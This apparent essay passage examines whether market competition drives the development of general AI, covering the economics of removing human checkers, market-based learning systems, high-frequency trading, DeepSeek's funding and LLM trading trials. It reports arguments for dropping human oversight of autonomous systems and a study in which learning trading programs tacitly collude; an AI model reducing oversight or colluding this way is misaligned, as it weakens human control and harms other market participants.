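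The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. If a person's work takes up half the original time, the job can become at most twice as fast. The incentive to remove that person also grows as the machine improves. If a job takes five minutes of machine work and five minutes of human checking, dropping the check makes it twice as fast, or eleven times as fast once the machine needs only thirty seconds.

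Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a human to approve each trade is too slow to compete. Most work isn't like that, and a firm that can wait a few minutes for each decision can get more decisions by hiring more checkers. But having to pay them gives the firm a financial reason to want autonomous machines. If a check costs a dollar and the machine's work costs two cents, the check makes up 98 per cent of the bill. The firm should still pay for it if one check in a hundred prevents a mistake that would have cost more than $100.

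The answer probably depends most on how that last number changes as machines improve. In "advanced chess", people play with help from a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's role shrank to preparing openings. An employer has no reason to pay a checker who introduces more errors than they catch. But every chess game ends with a clear result. In a field where nobody finds out for years whether the advice was good, an employer can't easily tell when checkers have started doing more harm than good, and may remove them too early or too late.

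Gwern adds that people mostly want results, such as reaching their destination rather than getting good directions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues agree in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people use agents for their results. Buyers will accept decisions somewhat worse than their own if these save enough effort, and will delegate things they would never have bothered to do, such as getting quotes from fifty plumbers. But the system has to know what its owner wants. Someone selling a house can easily explain that they want a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying a house cares about the commute, the schools, the light in the kitchen and dozens of other things they may not be able to put into words. Shahidi and colleagues expect this difference to predict where people adopt autonomous systems, which suggests a more uneven market than Gwern describes. Gwern accepts that regulation and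 the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but thinks the pressure towards autonomy will always exist.

### Does acting make a system smarter?

Gwern's more original argument is that a system that can act will also learn better, because it can choose its data. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 a component fails. Testing at random temperatures takes about a thousand tests. If the engineer instead tests at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it takes ten. In general, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

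For harder problems, a machine may have to choose its own actions to get useful data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains little to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

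Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an autonomous system must be at least as good as a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the system has learned when not to act, and Gwern concedes that such systems can be harder to build and need much more compute to train. The proof also doesn't account for buyers who may want a system that can't act, as a shop may want a till that the cashier can't open without a sale.

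The learning argument has a bigger gap, because it gives a good reason for autonomy in the laboratory but only a weak one for autonomy in what the laboratory sells. Choosing which examples to study is a kind of action, but it's a long way from running a business. A laboratory can let a system pick its own training data, play itself at Go or test its own code, and then sell a product that only gives advice. The language models of the 2020s also got remarkably far by predicting text that people had already written. But Gwern noticed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate an agent even though it was trained only to predict. If a tool can become an agent that easily, buyers who want agents will soon be able to get them.

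### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes how a collection of AI services, including one that develops new services, could provide general intelligence. He thinks the choice between one all-purpose agent and a mere tool is a false one. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers already combines components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler expects engineers to keep building this way, even for tasks as large as managing space transport, without any single component that can do everything.

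Many of these services would be autonomous, but Drexler argues that they needn't learn or set goals on their own. Tesla's cars act for themselves on the road, but they send their experience to a central developer, which trains the next version and tests it before release. With a thousand cars, the developer collects a given amount of experience a thousand times faster, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost, so a car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. This somewhat weakens Gwern's learning argument, since the system that chooses the data can be separate from the system that acts.

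Drexler also has an answer to Amdahl's law. He grants that some tactical situations call for machine speed, but finds the case for handing over strategic decisions "surprisingly weak". AI advisers could offer people several excellent options, and people could take their time choosing. Under the law, a person who takes up 1 per cent of the time limits the speed-up to a hundred, a much higher limit than two. This answer assumes that a rival would gain little by removing that last 1 per cent, which may be false in a war or a market crash.

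Events have mostly gone against Drexler on components. He expected developers to reach broad ability by combining narrow systems, but single language models turned out to be able to translate, summarise and program. Critics had already warned that building so many separate systems would cost too much, a cost the invented example puts at $2 million per task. Drexler hopes that AI will automate its own development. If automation cuts the price of a specialist in the example to $200,000, the general system is no longer cheaper at 10 million uses per task, however many tasks there are. But the best tool for building cheap specialists may well be a general model, in which case the market would need both.

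The same calculation explains why small specialised models appeal to companies that now use AI to run long processes. Suppose an insurer handles five million claims a year and its system calls a model forty times per claim. If half of those calls just read a date or an amount off a form, that one task accounts for 100 million calls a year. The task doesn't require knowledge of subjects like chemistry, so the insurer could send the routine calls to a small model and save the general one for unusual cases.

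It is hard to tell from buyers' choices whether they prefer general or specialised machines. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish suppliers that build their own foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from suppliers that customise somebody else's, such as Harvey, which serves lawyers. A law firm that pays Harvey is buying a specialised product and, indirectly, a general model. It is an open question whether successful customisers will later build their own models. Bresnahan and Gambardella's theory suggests that they will if their one line of business gets big enough.

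### What if one machine did everything?

One objection is that a fully general producer would undermine the market that rewarded it. *Where Does Intelligence Reside?* (Strauss, 2026) starts from Adam Smith's view that people trade because they make different things. The economist Allyn Young added in 1928 that specialisation leads to more specialisation, since each firm that narrows its work has to buy more from others, who can then narrow theirs. A single AI that could make everything would have no reason to buy anything, so trade would shrink and there would be fewer prices to show what was scarce.

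This goes too far as a prediction. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing takes time away from legal work. An AI company with limited compute would likewise gain by using it where its advantage is greatest and buying the rest, even if its machines were better at everything. Strauss accepts that general AI seems technically compatible with specialised producers, and notes that investors are funding both. He also describes how the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, attracted many specialised suppliers and was then adopted by rival laboratories.

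His argument works better as a reason why there is a limit to how much one company can profitably take over. Hayek's manufacturer knew to save tin because tin had a market price. A company that did everything in-house would have no such prices for the work passed between its departments, and would have to plan it by guesswork, like the committee that decided how many suits Moscow's Bolshevichka factory should sew in the 1960s.

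## Experiments: programs that compete for money

Economists have to assume a lot about traders to prove theorems about markets. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied markets more directly by building small economies in which programs earn and spend artificial money. These experiments test whether payment and bankruptcy are enough to produce problem-solving.

### The bucket brigade

A chess player who wants to learn from a forty-move win has to work out which moves caused it. A computer that gets a reward only at the end of a long task has the same problem. In the mid-1980s the American computer scientist John Holland proposed solving it with a chain of payments, which he called the *bucket brigade* after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

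Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe Holland's system in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. It consists of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and some money. Rules whose conditions fit the current situation make bids that depend on how much money they have. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them, which created the opportunity. Any outside reward goes to the rules that are active when it arrives. Those rules can then bid more next time, which enriches the rules before them, and over many attempts the money reaches the rules at the start of the chain. The system deletes bankrupt rules and adds new ones with a little starting money.

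In practice the chains seldom grew longer than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic blame the way Holland's rules shared rewards in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000). Many rules were active at once, so a rule could profit just by being active when a reward was paid, even if its action did harm. The system could also create money from nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber fixed the second fault in a 1987 design, but his programs could still take money from one another.

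### The Hayek machine

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, introduced a stricter design and named it the Hayek machine. The version that he and Igor Durdanovic published in 2000 runs as follows:

1. Each program simulates its next actions and estimates what the resulting situation would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder buys the sole right to act, and pays its bid to the program that held the right before.
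3. The winner acts and collects any reward. It then receives the winning bid from the next auction.
4. A program that has more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits.
5. Every program pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. The system deletes any program whose money falls below its starting capital.

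Baum and Durdanovic published the accounts for one puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides toy cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. The reward for solving the puzzle was 13.

| Turn | Program | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | A1198 | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
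| 5 | A1198 | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

The first three programs made money without receiving the reward, by leaving the cars in a position that another program would pay more for. A1198 won two auctions in a row, so it paid 13.85 to itself. It lost money overall on this puzzle because it had bid too much, though it made a profit on others. Programs that keep overbidding go broke and those that underbid lose their auctions, so the surviving bids become estimates of how close the puzzle is to a solution.

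The system relies on two rules. Some program always owns the right to act, and payments between programs never create or destroy money. If every program also accepts only profitable deals, a new program can make money only by increasing what the whole group earns from outside.

The main test was Blocks World, an old puzzle in AI research. The system has to copy a column of coloured blocks using blocks scattered over three other columns. It moves one block at a time and often has to move others out of the way to reach the one it needs. It earns a reward only if it signals that it has finished and the copy is right. People find this easy, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as the column gets taller.

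The best run started from random code and, after about a week on a late-1990s PC, solved almost 90 per cent of problems with columns 200 blocks high. None of the rival learning methods got past 8 blocks, although Baum and Durdanovic made their task easier by indicating when the copy was finished. The programs had also divided up the work, though nobody had assigned them roles. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks, a few "cleaners" removed wrong ones, and "closers" signalled that the copy was finished.

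The Hayek machine's best run used a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without that function, the machine managed about 50 blocks. The neural network reached 8 blocks with the same function and only 4 without it, so the Hayek machine did far better either way.

The system did less well on Rubik's cube. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled cube, for instance the first layer and two pieces of the next, and then stopped improving. Each further step required a longer sequence of moves that kept the solved pieces in place. Mutation almost never produced a program with such a sequence, so the economy rarely had a better program to reward.

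### Breaking the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke their own principles. In one, they replaced the auction with a lottery in which a higher bid only improved a program's chances, as some researchers in Holland's tradition had recommended. A program that had brought the puzzle close to a solution could now lose it to a low bidder for almost nothing. These runs never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

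Other versions let money into the system from outside, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because of a bug. The programs quickly came to rely on this money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When the tax was too high and money drained away, the economy collapsed, leaving more or less random programs. The programs and the method of selection were the same in all these runs, so selection by profit produced problem-solving only when programs had no other way to profit.

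Even with the right rules, such an economy is hard to keep going. A year later, Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a newer Hayek machine, for which Baum and Durdanovic had reported a solution to columns of any height. The rebuilt machine typically got stuck at five blocks. When Kwee and colleagues entered the five rules of the published solution by hand, it reached 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts, so the solution worked but the market hadn't found it. They had changed some details, such as allowing each program only one rule, so their result doesn't clearly refute the original report. But they wrote that making the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

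*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes market-based AI as a promising line of research that neural networks displaced, and argues that language models are a good reason to return to it.

### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each program is a set of written instructions for a language model. All the programs use the same model, which doesn't change during the experiment. One part of the instructions tells the model when to enter an auction, and another tells it what to do if it wins. As in the Hayek machine, the winner pays the previous winner, rewards go to the program that is acting when they arrive, and programs that run out of money are removed. Programs also pay rent, so an idle one eventually goes bankrupt.

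The first important change is that a new program gets a fixed bid slightly above the highest competing one, which guarantees it at least one trial. If the bid is more than its work earns, the program goes bankrupt. If the bid is less, the program makes a profit and produces offspring that bid slightly more, so the surviving bids rise towards what the work is worth. The second change is that the language model writes the new programs, by adjusting the instructions of rich programs and repairing those of bankrupt ones. Mutations are therefore informed guesses rather than the random changes the Hayek machine relied on.

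One line of programs, for example, carried out scientific derivations. The first had four general instructions. After five rounds of changes, the program had eight, including one to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and one to substitute the answer back into the original equations. These checks came from problems in cosmology, chemistry and pharmacology, and the program later used them to solve a problem in spectroscopy.

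Qi and colleagues tried the system on five tasks.

| Task | Economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (the MATH test) | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted model |
| Questions about company filings | 60% | 45% for one unrestricted model, 50% for programs that debate |
| Scientific research questions | 8.5% on average, 20% at best | 1.8% on average, 5% at best, for a rival self-improving system |
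| Chip design (energy multiplied by time, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted model, 80.2 for specialised software |
| Cost of sending data between cloud regions | $673 on average | $930 for a rival system that evolves code |

The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. The introduction gives 57.0 per cent without qualification, but a later table lists this as the best run and gives a mean of 43.9 per cent, below the single model's 51.9. The paper doesn't explain what this mean covers. On the scientific questions, the averages include checkpoints from during training. If the same is true here, the 43.9 includes stages when the programs still performed poorly. Even so, these figures don't establish that the economy usually beats the single model. The single model's score is also an officially reported figure, not the result of a rerun under the same conditions.

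Before training, the economy's programs scored 15.9 per cent, largely because Qi and colleagues had allowed each of them only one role and an answer of perhaps 50 to 200 words. The same model scores 51.9 per cent when it can write freely, so the economy mostly recovered ability that the restrictions had taken away. Organising the programs to do this is a real achievement, and it would be useful wherever each worker can see only part of a job, but it is different from creating ability.

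An economy also calls the model many times for each problem, and a single model might do better too if it had as many tries. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, says that the team plans to compare the approaches with equal computing budgets. (The article also repeats the 57 per cent without mentioning that it is a best run.)

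The other results vary in strength. On the financial test, the economy beat the single model by three questions out of 20. In chip design, most of the improvement came from using a language model at all, since one model working alone cut the score from 80.2 to 43.1 and the economy cut it by only another 9 per cent. The cloud task gives the best evidence, because the economy beat its rival with the same underlying model and a tenth as many rounds, and a group of programs without market selection got no lower than $999 with the same number of attempts as the economy.

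To find out which parts of the market mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time on the financial questions.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without copying rich programs | 33.5% |
| Without repairing bankrupt ones | 26.0% |
| One unrestricted model | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, or fewer than one question in 20. Removing either way of making new programs lowered it far more and left the economy well behind the single model. So the auction, which is the part most like Hayek's price system, contributed least, and the breeding of new programs contributed most. The two aren't fully separate, because the payments determine which programs count as rich. But choosing which programs to breed by some other score might give much of the same benefit.

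Qi and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether markets favour general over narrow ability. Each financial program could use only one of four tools, so they added one that could use all four. It multiplied for a while and then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each. The generalist's instructions had to guard against every kind of mistake, and specialists with more specific instructions often outbid it. This is evidence against general instructions, not general-purpose systems, since all the specialists ran on one general model. New specialists also cost almost nothing to write, whereas in the earlier break-even example the general system won because specialists were expensive to build.

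### Traders who choose at random

The programs in these experiments improved because the system kept replacing them. A discovery from the late 1980s suggests that some markets hardly need capable participants. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerised trading, the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote trading programs and challenged him to enter one too. According to Sunder's *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), he and Dhananjay Gode responded with a single line of code that picked prices at random.

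The market held twelve copies of the program, six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a value for a unit and each seller had a cost, but none had any information about the others. Buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices, and a trade took place whenever the two met. The only restriction was that no program could offer a price at which it would lose money.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reported that such markets achieve close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Business students trading under the same rules achieved close to 99 per cent, according to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012). Gode and Sunder spent months searching their software for a bug that would explain their result. They found several bugs, but none that changed it.

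Suppose units are selling for about £80. A buyer who values one at £150 bids at random up to that amount, so it will often bid more than £80, while a buyer who values one at £50 never can. Similarly, sellers with low costs often ask for less than £80, and sellers with high costs never do. Most units therefore pass from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers who value them most, though no trader is aiming for this. Some gains are lost when a buyer who values a unit less happens to get it, but in a simplified version that Gode and Sunder analysed mathematically, the expected loss never exceeded about 20 per cent.

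Gode and Sunder credited the rules of the market, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the restriction on losses isn't a market rule. A grain exchange doesn't know the most a miller would pay for wheat, and it can't stop the miller from bringing more cash than that. Traders themselves refuse to trade at a loss, which is a basic form of rationality. Random traders without the restriction did noticeably worse. Prices among random traders also didn't settle down as they do among people. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, prices in a typical period varied about five times as much with random traders (a standard deviation of 8.53) as with human ones (1.70), while programs with a simple way of learning nearly matched the human figure (1.74). *Zero is Not Enough* likewise found that traders need some elementary learning to behave like people.

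Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the restriction, but refusing a loss takes very little intelligence. The experiment still shows that a market can reach a nearly perfect outcome without clever participants, so a market's efficiency is poor evidence that it has made anybody smart. It also shows that private reward can differ from public benefit. When random traders already capture 99 per cent of the gains from trade, a cleverer trader can still get rich, but almost entirely at the others' expense.

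However, these traders only had to share out goods whose value each already knew, not invent anything. In Blocks World, programs with random code failed until selection had built up a stock of useful ones. Good rules can apparently substitute for intelligence in exchanging goods, but much less in discovering something new.

### Who sets the rules in a real economy?

In all these experiments the designers decided what counted as success, and a computer checked it. Programs couldn't profit by passing off a wrong column as right, whereas companies can profit from products that only seem to work. The designers also enforced property rights perfectly. In a real economy people make money by fraud, by polluting, or by copying inventions they haven't paid for, and courts and governments have to stop them. The runs with broken rules suggest that this enforcement matters a great deal. The Hayek machine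 didn't work without an authority outside the competition, although Land usually treats politics as something that slows the process down.

Bankruptcy doesn't stop every abuse either. Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eliminates a group of colluding programs if every part of the group that could survive loses money in its dealings with the rest. A profitable cartel can last, and may even become a monopoly.

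As well as enforcing the rules, the designers arranged the problems in an order meant to help the programs learn, which customers don't usually do. Baum and Durdanovic presented small puzzles first and made them bigger as the programs improved. Qi and colleagues went from easy mathematics problems to hard ones, and when they reversed the order, accuracy ended at about 47 per cent instead of 57.

These economies are also much simpler than the one Hayek described, in which each person knows a small part of the whole and prices convey the rest. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the Hayek machine sells the entire world to one program at a time, so every bidder must value everything. A real economy is divided into separate goods, and a dealer in iron ore can ignore the price of haircuts. They propose a version with many goods, but it requires prices that balance all the markets at once,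 which are often too hard to compute.

The biggest gap concerns the source of the programs' ability. The Hayek machine began with random code, so it shows that payment and bankruptcy can produce problem-solving from almost nothing, at least on puzzles. Economy of Minds started with a language model that could already do mathematics and read company accounts. Trading changed the model's instructions but not the model itself, which Qi and colleagues name as a key limitation.

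Companies train such models with a central procedure that measures a model's errors and adjusts billions of numbers together to reduce them. This is nothing like an auction, and the parts of the model own nothing and can't go bankrupt. Training does resemble a market mathematically. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that one can calculate prices in a market with a fixed structure by working backwards from what consumers will pay, much as training works backwards from the model's errors. But in training, one organisation does the whole calculation for a goal it has chosen.

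In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because using the market is costly. People have to find out prices and negotiate contracts, and it's often cheaper for a manager to tell employees what to do. Companies therefore plan their internal work even though they operate in a market, and the training of a large model is part of that planned work. Training even does part of what Hayek thought a central office could not do, because it gathers the written knowledge of millions of people in one place. Competition still affects which companies can afford to train a model and which of them survive. But it selects among only a few companies, whereas the Hayek machine needed a thousand programs and hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn how to stack blocks.

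## Observation: what financial trading rewards

The claim that markets drive the development of intelligent machines should be easiest to test in financial trading. A trader can act on a good forecast within seconds, and the profit doesn't depend on a customer who may mistake a plausible answer for a good one. Machines have also largely replaced people in trading. According to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), people on trading floors handled most transactions as recently as the 1990s, and now almost all trading is electronic. Trading therefore seems to favour machines over people, but it mostly rewards them for narrow abilities.

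### A small edge, repeated

A firm with a better forecast makes money by buying what the market underprices and selling what it overprices. The forecast only has to be slightly better. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who said the firm was "right 50.75 percent of the time" and that this was enough to make billions.

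A fund that places £1 bets at even odds and wins 50.75 per cent of them gains 1.5p per bet on average. Its expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the swings due to luck grow only with the square root of that number.

| Bets | Expected gain | Typical swing from luck | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1.50 | £10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | £150 | £100 | 7% |
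| 1,000,000 | £15,000 | £1,000 | practically none |

This only works if the bets are independent and cheap to place. A fee of 1.5p per bet would take the whole gain.

Machine learning can increase such an edge. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared ways of forecasting stock returns. Decision trees and neural networks did best, because they can find signals that matter only in combination. For example, what a recent rise in a share's price predicts may depend on how heavily the share trades. In some cases, strategies using these forecasts performed twice as well as leading strategies based on older statistical methods.

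The forecasts were still very poor by ordinary standards. According to *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, they explained about 0.33 to 0.40 per cent of the monthly variation in individual stocks' returns, while the better linear methods explained about 0.26 per cent. If forecasts and returns both follow a bell curve, explaining 0.40 per cent of the variation corresponds to getting the direction right about 52 per cent of the time, and explaining 0.26 per cent corresponds to about 51.6 per cent.

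Later studies mostly agree that machine learning beats traditional models at this task. But they test it on past data, with the benefit of knowing which signals turned out to be worth studying, which investors at the time did not know. Gu and colleagues found that every method relied mainly on momentum (whether a share has been rising or falling), liquidity (how easily it trades) and volatility. A program can calculate all of these without knowing what the company makes.

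### The race for speed

A firm can also make money from information that everybody has, if it reacts first. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. A fund that holds the same shares should now cost more too, but for an instant an offer to sell it at the old price is still open. Fast traders race to accept the offer before the seller can cancel it.

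*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long this opportunity lasted. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded stayed at around 0.08 index points. Competition reduces such profits in most businesses, but here it only made the winners faster, and the opportunity remained worth about $75 million a year.

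Aquilina and colleagues measured such races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary records leave out orders that arrive too late, so the team obtained every message that traders sent to the exchange about its 350 largest companies during nine weeks in 2015. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, and races made up about 22 per cent of the index's trading volume. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. An average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

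Trading firms have spent heavily to win speed races, paying for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops next to exchanges. They have also moved their trading programs from software into hardware. Some of this engineering is impressive, but a language model is useless in these races because they end long before it can produce a word.

Speed pays because an exchange processes orders one at a time, so somebody always comes first, even when all traders see the news at the same moment and have identical equipment. Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second instead. Traders who reacted within the same interval would then compete on price, and being a microsecond faster would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races to trade first would cut what investors pay to trade by 17 per cent. As with the Hayek machine, what the market rewards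 depends on rules chosen by somebody outside the competition.

### What trading gave DeepSeek

The best case for a link between trading and general-purpose AI is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund firm founded in 2015. It uses computers to pick investments, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the AI laboratory DeepSeek in 2023. One of its funds had beaten its stock index by 24 percentage points a year for almost eight years, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants* (2026). That is hard to put down to luck, although the fund then lost 15.7 per cent in one week of July 2026, when AI shares fell. A rival firm blamed a simultaneous fall in signals that usually offset one another, such as momentum and liquidity.

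High-Flyer gave DeepSeek money, chips and people. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that the firm built a computer with 1,100 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for about 200 million yuan. It then spent a billion yuan on another with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At most five companies in China were thought to own that many. High-Flyer lent DeepSeek staff at the start, and its research budget paid for the work. In 2024 it was still DeepSeek's only funder, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. High-Flyer could afford this. Its funds returned 56.6 per cent on average in 2025, and an investor quoted in *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (The Business Times, 2026) put its revenue that year at more than $700 million.

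But Liang told 于 that trading didn't need all those chips, and that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing. He attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do, and said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for building large models. Venture capitalists had been reluctant to fund such research because they wanted products that could be sold soon.

Liang has an obvious reason to talk like this, because he is trying to hire idealistic researchers. Some people suspected that the AI work was advertising for the funds. Liang replied that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public, and The Business Times confirms that it had stopped taking outside money. Fortune (2025) gives a less idealistic account, in which High-Flyer lost money after the Chinese government tightened its rules on computerised trading, then turned towards advanced AI partly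 to fit the government's priorities. Both accounts may be true, and neither suggests that Liang built general models because they would trade better.

High-Flyer made money by solving a narrow trading problem well, and its owner then chose to spend that money on pursuing general intelligence. A different owner could have spent it on something unrelated to AI. This supports the idea that markets can put large sums in the hands of people who want to build AI, but it's a poor example of market demand for general intelligence.

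DeepSeek has since become more commercial. It raised about 51 billion yuan in 2026, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, Huxiu reported in *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). The newsletter The Low Down published what it describes as an unconfirmed transcript of Liang's meeting with investors, in which he says that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive. He says he hasn't worked out its business model in China, but thinks that selling access to its models could support the company if technical progress stopped. Asked about AI agents for particular industries, he gives finance a lower priority than coding and a general-purpose agent.

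### When trading programs hold back

Even a program that learns to trade profitably may make prices less accurate. Suppose a share trades at £100 and two funds both know that it's worth £110. Each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and they pay the final price for every share. If each fund does the best it can given what the other is doing, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to about £106.70, and each makes about £11,100. If both hold back and buy only 2,500, each makes £12,500, but the price stops at £105 and so reflects less of what they know.

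Holding back is normally hard to sustain, because either fund could cheat. If one buys 3,750 shares while the other sticks to 2,500, the first makes about £14,100. People might solve this with a secret agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated markets in which informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to hold back without communicating.

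Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. In an earlier version of their paper, they attributed the damage to prices to both "artificial intelligence and stupidity". When random trading is light and many other investors ignore information about the share's value, the price reveals whether somebody has bought too aggressively. The programs learn to respond to a suspicious price by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. Under other conditions, the cause is a flaw in how the programs learn. If a program tries an aggressive trade and loses money through bad luck, it rates the strategy as a failure and seldom tries it again, so it never corrects the error. Since all the programs share this flaw, they end up trading cautiously and profiting from one another's caution.

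Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs had none. That distinction matters in court, but the price in the example is equally wrong whether the funds agreed to hold back or learned to. A better reason for caution is that the programs in the simulation were fairly simple, so the result doesn't establish that real trading firms' programs behave the same way. The simulation does show that the first link can fail even among well-informed traders, since a learning flaw raised their profits.

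### Language models with money to trade

Since late 2025, several groups have tested whether general-purpose systems can trade. The research firm Nof1 organised a contest called Alpha Arena, which was covered in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models use two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, to bet on events such as elections, temperatures and award shows. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) run two cryptocurrency platforms, and their *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* records the results of users' trading agents on them.

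| Trial | Sample | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | 6 models, 17 days | Real, $10,000 each | Two gained 22% and 5%, four lost 42–59% |
| Prediction Arena on Kalshi | 6 models, 57 days | Real, $10,000 each | All lost, by 16–31% |
| Prediction Arena on Polymarket | The same 6 models, 4 weeks | Real | Average loss of 1.1% |
| Barton and colleagues, first platform | 3,505 accounts, 21 days | Real | 16.2% made a profit |
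| Barton and colleagues, second platform | 353 completed trades, 4 days | Mostly simulated | 41% of trades won, against 50% for human customers of a real exchange |

(The Alpha Arena figures come from ForkLog's final balances. Jiemian puts the worst loss, by OpenAI's GPT-5, above 62 per cent.)

These samples are less informative than they look. Someone with Renaissance's edge would need to make about 18,000 even bets before the gain could be clearly distinguished from luck, and no model makes close to that many in a 17-day contest. Rankings also change between tests. DeepSeek's model came second in Alpha Arena but last in a six-week test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Alibaba's Qwen won both, which may reflect skill, but with about ten models in the Hong Kong test, the Alpha Arena winner would also win there by chance roughly one time in ten. The 3,505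 accounts all used the same model, and 1,544 of them once bought the same token within an hour, so they are far from being 3,505 independent tests. Their platform also charged 2.3 per cent on every purchase or sale, a fee that would have ruined many good traders.

Some trials had better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents built on language models could trade profitably and often beat simply buying and holding. But one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from a loss of 39 per cent to a gain of 22 per cent, depending on which model it used. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models and found that those with high scores on general tests didn't necessarily trade better.

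The trials are more useful as evidence of the agents' mistakes. On Barton and colleagues' second platform, agents typically borrowed enough to take positions five times as large as the money backing them, whether markets were calm or volatile. How much they borrowed depended mainly on a risk setting their owner chose. When several leading models were given the same 416 recorded situations, their decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality. In Prediction Arena, models that did more web research performed no better.

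A good forecast can also fail to make money if the bets are sized badly. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) calculated what different ways of betting would have earned using forecasts by 18 leading models, each covering at least 600 events. Simple betting rules didn't produce consistent profits, even for accurate models. A rule that sized each bet by how far the forecast differed from the price did produce consistent profits for the stronger models. So some models' forecasts contained information that the price had missed, but profiting from it also took skill at sizing bets, which is separate from forecasting and much narrower.

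### Where a generalist has an edge

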